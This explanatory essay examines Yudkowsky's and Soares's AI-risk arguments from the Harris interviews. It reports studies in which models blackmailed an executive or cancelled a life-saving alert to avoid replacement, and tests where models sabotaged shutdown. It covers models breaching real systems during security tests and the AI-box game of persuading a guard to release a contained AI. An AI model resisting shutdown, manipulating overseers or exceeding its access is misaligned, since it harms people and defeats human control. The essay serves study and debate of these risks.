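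Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky explains in the rules that if people knew what had worked, they would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He told Harris that the secrecy also puts everyone else in the position they would be in with a real AI, where they can't know what it will try. He calls this "cognitive uncontainability". A person can work through every possible game of tic-tac-toe and say for certain what an opponent cannot do, but nobody can do that with a system they understand poorly. People in the Middle Ages who were shown a design for an air conditioner, he said, would not see why it should cool a room any better than a magic symbol, because it uses laws of nature they hadn't discovered. He thinks the human brain also follows laws that are still unknown, so people can't list everything that might change their minds.

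Harris asked Yudkowsky to describe, at least in general terms, how he had won. Yudkowsky said there was no secret trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

Yudkowsky told Harris only about these two wins. He had played three more games after people began to offer him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The researcher Carl Shulman, who let him out in the first of these, said afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and had mainly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. Shulman doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. Another player, Tuxedage, won a game, then accepted two more to find out whether the win had been skill or luck, and lost both.

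The first two gatekeepers were sure they would refuse, but both gave in. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says, as Tyson did, that they would simply pull the plug. But the games don't measure how often a guard would give in, because there were very few of them, none of Yudkowsky's transcripts is public, and he chose his opponents. His stated policy was to play only people who wanted to use a box to contain a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine how it would persuade them, though he relaxed this for the high-stakes games. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

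His rules also leave out much of what a careful laboratory would do. The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends. If the AI player claims to have a cure for cancer, the cure counts as real in the game, and the AI player decides the results of the gatekeeper's tests. A laboratory could require several people to agree and check the cure itself. On the other hand, only a human was playing the AI. Shulman thought the game provided a little evidence, but he still supported boxing as a precaution that took little effort and would work best on machines only modestly smarter than people.

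### The fortress on the moon

By 2025, AI development seemed to have taken a different course from the one this debate assumed. Harris reminded Yudkowsky that he had spent years imagining a laboratory where a machine was sealed off from the internet and someone faced a tense decision about whether to release it. Instead, companies gave millions of people access to a model as soon as it was plausibly useful, and learned of its faults afterwards.

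Yudkowsky answered that he had deliberately argued from the hardest case. People used to tell him that they would put a superintelligence in a fortress on the moon and blow it up if anything went wrong. This was easy to promise because they would never have to build the fortress. He could have replied that companies would train their AIs on computers connected to the internet before anyone had tested them for safety. "In reality, the future companies are just careless," he said, but nobody would have believed him then, and he couldn't have proved it. So he granted them the fortress and asked whether the people talking to the machine inside it were secure. He thought this should have won the argument, but it didn't.

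Soares described the same shift in argument at the museum's debate in March 2026, according to AMNH's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). People had first told him that nobody would be dumb enough to connect such an AI to the internet, and then that nobody would be dumb enough to train one to run autonomously. Companies now do both. Eric Schmidt, who was also on stage, thought there was plenty of evidence that people could contain a superintelligence if one appeared, and said that other AIs would control it.

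Arguing from the hardest case was reasonable in 2002, when nobody could know how companies would behave. But it made the danger appear to depend on a machine that could talk anyone into anything, which is the least certain part of Yudkowsky's argument. Companies have since connected AIs to the internet without any AI having to persuade a guard.

### Models in invented emergencies

Harris also mentioned a test he had read about in *The Atlantic*, in which Anthropic placed an imaginary executive in a room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen. AI models that were about to be replaced often shut off the room's alarms.

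The test comes from Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In the more extreme scenario that Harris described, most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would have saved the executive's life.

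The researchers had designed these situations to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had made sure it would come across the damaging secret. They knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55% of runs) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (7%). This counts against the idea that the models were only playing along with an obvious fiction. The study didn't measure how often a model would do this at work, but it shows that models can produce the behaviour Yudkowsky predicted without anyone training them to blackmail.

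Palisade Research tested the off switch more directly. It gave models from four companies a series of basic maths problems and warned them after the third that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that some OpenAI models avoided shutdown by default, and that they might try to sabotage it even when the prompt told them to allow it. This resembles the coffee robot's behaviour, since shutdown would have left the problems unfinished. But companies train these models heavily to complete tasks, so the behaviour could be a habit from that training rather than the result of planning.

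### How persuasive is a chatbot?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, provides better evidence on persuasion than the box games. In the study, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about political issues. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

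These effects are large for a short conversation with a machine, but they fall far short of what the fortress argument requires. A participant loses nothing by changing their mind about a policy, whereas a guard has decided in advance to refuse and knows why. The study measured an average shift across thousands of people, but a confined AI might need only one guard to give in. It also tested models from 2025, so its results don't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

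### When models reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after being told the systems were simulated. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cited these alongside similar admissions from OpenAI and Meta and compared them to cockroaches, because someone who sees one at home probably has an infestation.

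Others see the same events as ordinary security failures. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the important issues. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discussed an OpenAI agent that had breached a Medicare portal. He argued that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

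Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, holds a similar view. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he dismisses as "complete and absolute nonsense" the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He thinks agents are different from chatbots because they can act, and that people should worry about risks such as cybersecurity and about who is liable when a product does harm.

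Kaplan is right that these incidents can be explained without a machine that resents its makers, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict such a machine. In 2018 Yudkowsky said that all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with the Terminator, and at the 2026 debate Soares said the danger was indifference, not malice. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The incidents fit the coffee example in one respect, because a model caused harm while trying to finish its job. None involved a machine deceiving its guards to stay free.

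### Is intelligence the same as power?

In *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questioned the claim that intelligence would make a machine uncontrollable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, he and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. By that definition, a very capable AI can still have little power if people limit what it may access, monitor what it does and keep ways to stop it. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI is less likely to persuade a guard to release it than Yudkowsky thinks.

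Soares replies that intelligence produces power. At the 2026 debate, he said humans are dangerous because of their intelligence, not because someone handed them guns. He argued that 10,000 people left naked on the savanna would eventually build nuclear weapons. But this took our ancestors many thousands of years, and they had hands, land and nobody watching over them. A machine in a well-run data centre would start with none of these advantages, though Soares expects it to think much faster than they did.

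Narayanan's safeguards would also have to stay in place while companies compete to sell agents that can do more without supervision. Anthropic's models reached real systems because someone had misconfigured a test and left it connected to the internet, although the people who ran the tests believed the models were contained. Better engineering can prevent that mistake, and the mistake doesn't prove that containment is impossible.

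## How much warning would there be, and what could be done?

Safeguards take time to build, so it matters how long people would have between the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one they couldn't control. In 2018 Yudkowsky told Harris that the gap might be a year or less, which he called rapid capability gain. He said the scenario he feared would not happen if an AGI took 20 years to become overwhelmingly powerful.

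### The case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's main evidence was AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player. In MIRI's transcript, he imagines a talented person who has never learned Go from anyone and has one day alone with a board. That person would play very badly, because human skill at Go comes from centuries of masters teaching students. AlphaZero started from nothing and surpassed that skill in less than a day. Yudkowsky thought this showed that one mind can beat a whole civilisation.

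The Go programs also changed Yudkowsky's argument. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he recalled that he had mostly argued from self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so gets better at redesigning itself. But Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all humans in about two years, and none of them redesigned itself. Engineers had found a better and simpler design. Yudkowsky had bet against AlphaGo, so progress was faster than even he expected. Forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open were less surprised. The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, they gave it a 65% chance of winning.

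For listeners who wanted more than the example of Go, Yudkowsky recommended his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which argues from the evolution of the brain. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have taken longer and longer to make each improvement to our ancestors' brains. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', so our extra ability didn't need a hundred times as much tissue either.

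The human brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could have gone to the immune system instead. Evolution tends to shift energy between uses until an extra unit would help equally in any of them. If better brain design had made additional tissue less useful, brains should have shrunk. They grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that additional tissue became more useful as the design improved.

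Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate. An AI working on its own design would improve faster as it became more capable. The paper describes this with k, a number borrowed from the physics of chain reactions. Here, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is one half, the first improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is two, the tenth round alone brings more than a thousand improvements. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to stall or to break through, with little in between.

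He expects it to look for gains in its code first, because building a chip factory takes years. An improvement of 0.1% every hour, compounded, multiplies ability more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than a project that returns a hundredfold after a year.

The evidence from brains is good evidence against the view that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, but it is much weaker as a forecast. It concerns how evolution, a blind process, improved one family of apes, and the paper grants that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers are almost certainly different.

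### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Harris interviewed a month later in *Hidden Motives* (2018), was Yudkowsky's main opponent on how fast AI would advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records their arguments on the blog they shared in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011. "Foom" is their name for an explosive gain in ability by a single system.

*Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) describes a scenario in which a small team finds a major innovation that makes its AI good enough to help find several more. Within hours to months, the AI becomes more powerful than "the entire rest of the world put together". This requires that one small project could outrun everyone else, including all the other AI projects. Someone can doubt that and still believe that machines will soon be far smarter than people, and that an economy of such machines would grow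 much faster than ours. If no small project could outrun everyone else, Hanson thinks law, competition and social norms could restrain a rogue AI much as they restrain companies and governments, which are already more powerful than most individuals.

AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's mind. He replied in October 2017 that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools. He expected that a machine with skills as broad as the world economy would need the same complexity.

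Yudkowsky summarised this for Harris as the claim that current systems are immature and narrow, and that things will change when they become general. His reply was, "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending?" He couldn't remember whether Hanson had answered. Hanson had already said that the most important evidence would be how complicated the strongest broad systems turned out to be, and had granted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

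Language models are the first good test of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and each can claim part of the result. One fairly simple design learns to write code, translate and discuss law. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also sides with Yudkowsky in a related dispute about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought it unpromising, and today's leading models need nothing from it. But those models, unlike AlphaZero, learn from a vast body of human writing, and several companies have built comparable ones, with no small team leaving everyone else behind. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson later told Hanania that the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world was below 1%.

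### Smoke without an alarm

A slower build-up would help only if people acted on it. When Harris asked how that might happen, Yudkowsky summarised his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight three-person groups did nothing, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. Each person glanced at the others, who were also trying to look calm.

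A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of an actual AGI would serve as a fire alarm for AI. He expected plenty of warning signs, but thought people could always dispute what they meant.

Yudkowsky thought experts' feelings about timing would be no help, because not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is a few years away or fifty. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky also told Harris that Fermi had once guessed 50 years, but he admits in his essay that he didn't keep the source.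 He picked striking cases, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%.

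Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that the researchers were inventing numbers. Readers of the essay suggested that the first group, having just estimated dates for several particular jobs, may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them.

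None of this shows that AGI is near. Yudkowsky argued that people should start work anyway, using an example from Stuart Russell. If we knew that an alien spaceship would arrive in 30 years, we wouldn't put off preparing because 30 years is a long time. Harris added that a date is reassuring only if we know how long the preparation takes, since ten years is not enough if it takes twelve.

Hanson disagreed about what early work would achieve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will understand the problem better later, and that money spent on it now can't be spent on something else. This fairly challenges the aliens example, which assumes there is something useful to do today. But the objection holds only if that understanding comes early enough to use, which depends on how fast AI develops.

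### A race that a careful laboratory would lose

Harris suspected that competition would make all this worse. Yudkowsky said the "big big problem" was that nobody knew how to make a safe AI, however good their intentions. He called the arms race the "little big problem". DeepMind might want to build a nice AI and China might be responsible, he said, but Russia could then copy China's code and remove the safeties. He thought there was no point in discussing who would win the race while every competitor was building something unsafe.

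A laboratory that knew how to align an AI could still lose the race to a less careful rival. Yudkowsky feared that an aligned AI might take two years longer to build than one whose makers don't really understand it. Suppose a careful laboratory could switch on an unsafe AI today but spends two more years making it safe. If its nearest rival is 18 months behind, the rival's unsafe AI starts running six months before the safe one is ready. The careful laboratory therefore needs a lead of more than two years, plus whatever time its AI needs to protect anyone, and it would lose that lead entirely if a spy stole its code.

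Everyone might be better off if all the laboratories slowed down, but one that slows alone may only fall behind. Yudkowsky calls this a coordination problem, and explained it with an example from *Inadequate Equilibria* in which someone builds Danslist, a better website for second-hand goods than Craigslist. Buyers and sellers each wait for the other to move, so everyone stays on Craigslist, though nobody wants to. Scientists stayed with expensive journals for ten years for the same reason. When Harris asked how society might get better at such problems, Yudkowsky imagined something like Kickstarter, where people commit to act only if enough others do. He called this a fairy tale and not a prediction.

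Harris wondered whether the AI problem might be easier to solve, since relatively few people, perhaps 10,000, would have to change their behaviour. He also hoped that good AI would fight off bad AI, as security software fights malicious code. Yudkowsky rejected both ideas, arguing that an AGI could gain ability too quickly for gradual changes in incentives to matter, and that an AI simple enough for its makers to understand would be too weak to defend them against an unrestrained superintelligence.

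Yudkowsky proposed that the first AGI should do one narrow job. It would install off switches in the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, and shut the chips down if anyone tried to build something too intelligent. This would end the race without requiring the machine to understand human values. It would also give whoever built it the power to shut down everyone else's GPUs, and Yudkowsky did not explain to Harris who would authorise that.

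### The halt

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to do this job. They told Harris on Making Sense that alignment research had progressed too little compared with AI itself, and that it had become clear the two lines "were not going to cross". MIRI therefore stopped relying on a technical solution and began to warn people. One of them had prepared a book's worth of arguments for meetings with policymakers, and was surprised that many accepted the basic case almost at once. People in Silicon Valley, whose salaries depended on rejecting it, had been much harder to persuade.

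In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt and suggest making it illegal to run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They accept that governments might, as a last resort, have to destroy a secret data centre by force. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned the idea into a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

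The agreement's drafters concede two serious difficulties. Better training methods could make a limit on computing power less effective, and governments do not yet have the will to sign. The agreement also restricts research to address the first difficulty, but inspectors can find a large data centre far more easily than a few people with a new idea. The threat of force raises another objection, because an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

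It is also unclear when a halt would end. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said a few years would not be enough to solve alignment. He hoped people would use the time to find ways of making humans more intelligent, and he would have exempted AI trained only on biology from the halt. A halt could last a very long time, and people would miss out on whatever more capable AI might have given them, including new medicines. Anyone who shares Hanson's estimate of the danger will think these losses far outweigh the reduction in risk.

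The agreement would be easier to keep if governments believed the book. The problem would then resemble Danslist, since nobody gains by building a machine that kills its builders and each country mainly needs assurance that the others will stop too. A government that thinks the risk is small and the military advantage large has a reason to cheat even when everyone else complies. Persuading governments of the danger would therefore help enforce the agreement as well as get it signed.

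### What the guests did not foresee

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares told Harris they were surprised that AIs had spent so long able to talk and write some code without also being able to do AI research. Until recently most of the field, Yudkowsky included, had expected computers to master mathematics and science before they could write a school essay. Instead, the two said, models could write essays and solve some classes of mathematical problem but were "not doing original brilliant math research".

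That description went out of date within about a year. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results.

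The guests say they can predict only where AI will end up, not how it will get there, so wrong guesses about how AI will develop don't refute their main claim. But rapid capability gain is a claim about how AI will develop. The years in which chatbots were useful but limited are some evidence against it, and they gave the public time to get used to AI and argue about it. The jump in mathematics shows that a plateau in one skill is a poor guide to the following year's progress.

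The evidence on whether AI is now speeding up its own development is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

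Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up that October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

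Doubling the speed of research is a far smaller speedup than AlphaZero's single day of training suggests, but it still matters for the two-year example. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but doesn't speed up safety research, a rival who was two years behind may catch up in one, while the careful laboratory still needs two years for its safety work.

### Has the alarm rung?

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement, and models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 without prompting an emergency response.

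The reaction in 2026 was stronger. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark put the number at about 1,337, including senior people from all the major Western laboratories. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

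This goes against part of what Yudkowsky predicted. In his essay, he expected the heads of major research groups to keep writing articles about the folly of such worries until almost the end. An open letter also resembles the Kickstarter he had dismissed as a fairy tale, and it works partly like an alarm, because a researcher who signs with a thousand colleagues is much less likely to look panicky.

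People know what to do when they hear a fire alarm, but they have not agreed on how to respond to warnings about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Yudkowsky's prediction that no warning sign would be beyond dispute has held, but hardly any event could meet that standard.

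Amodei would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even 90 days is only about an eighth of the two years that Yudkowsky feared alignment might need, though companies would have to repeat the wait for each much stronger model.
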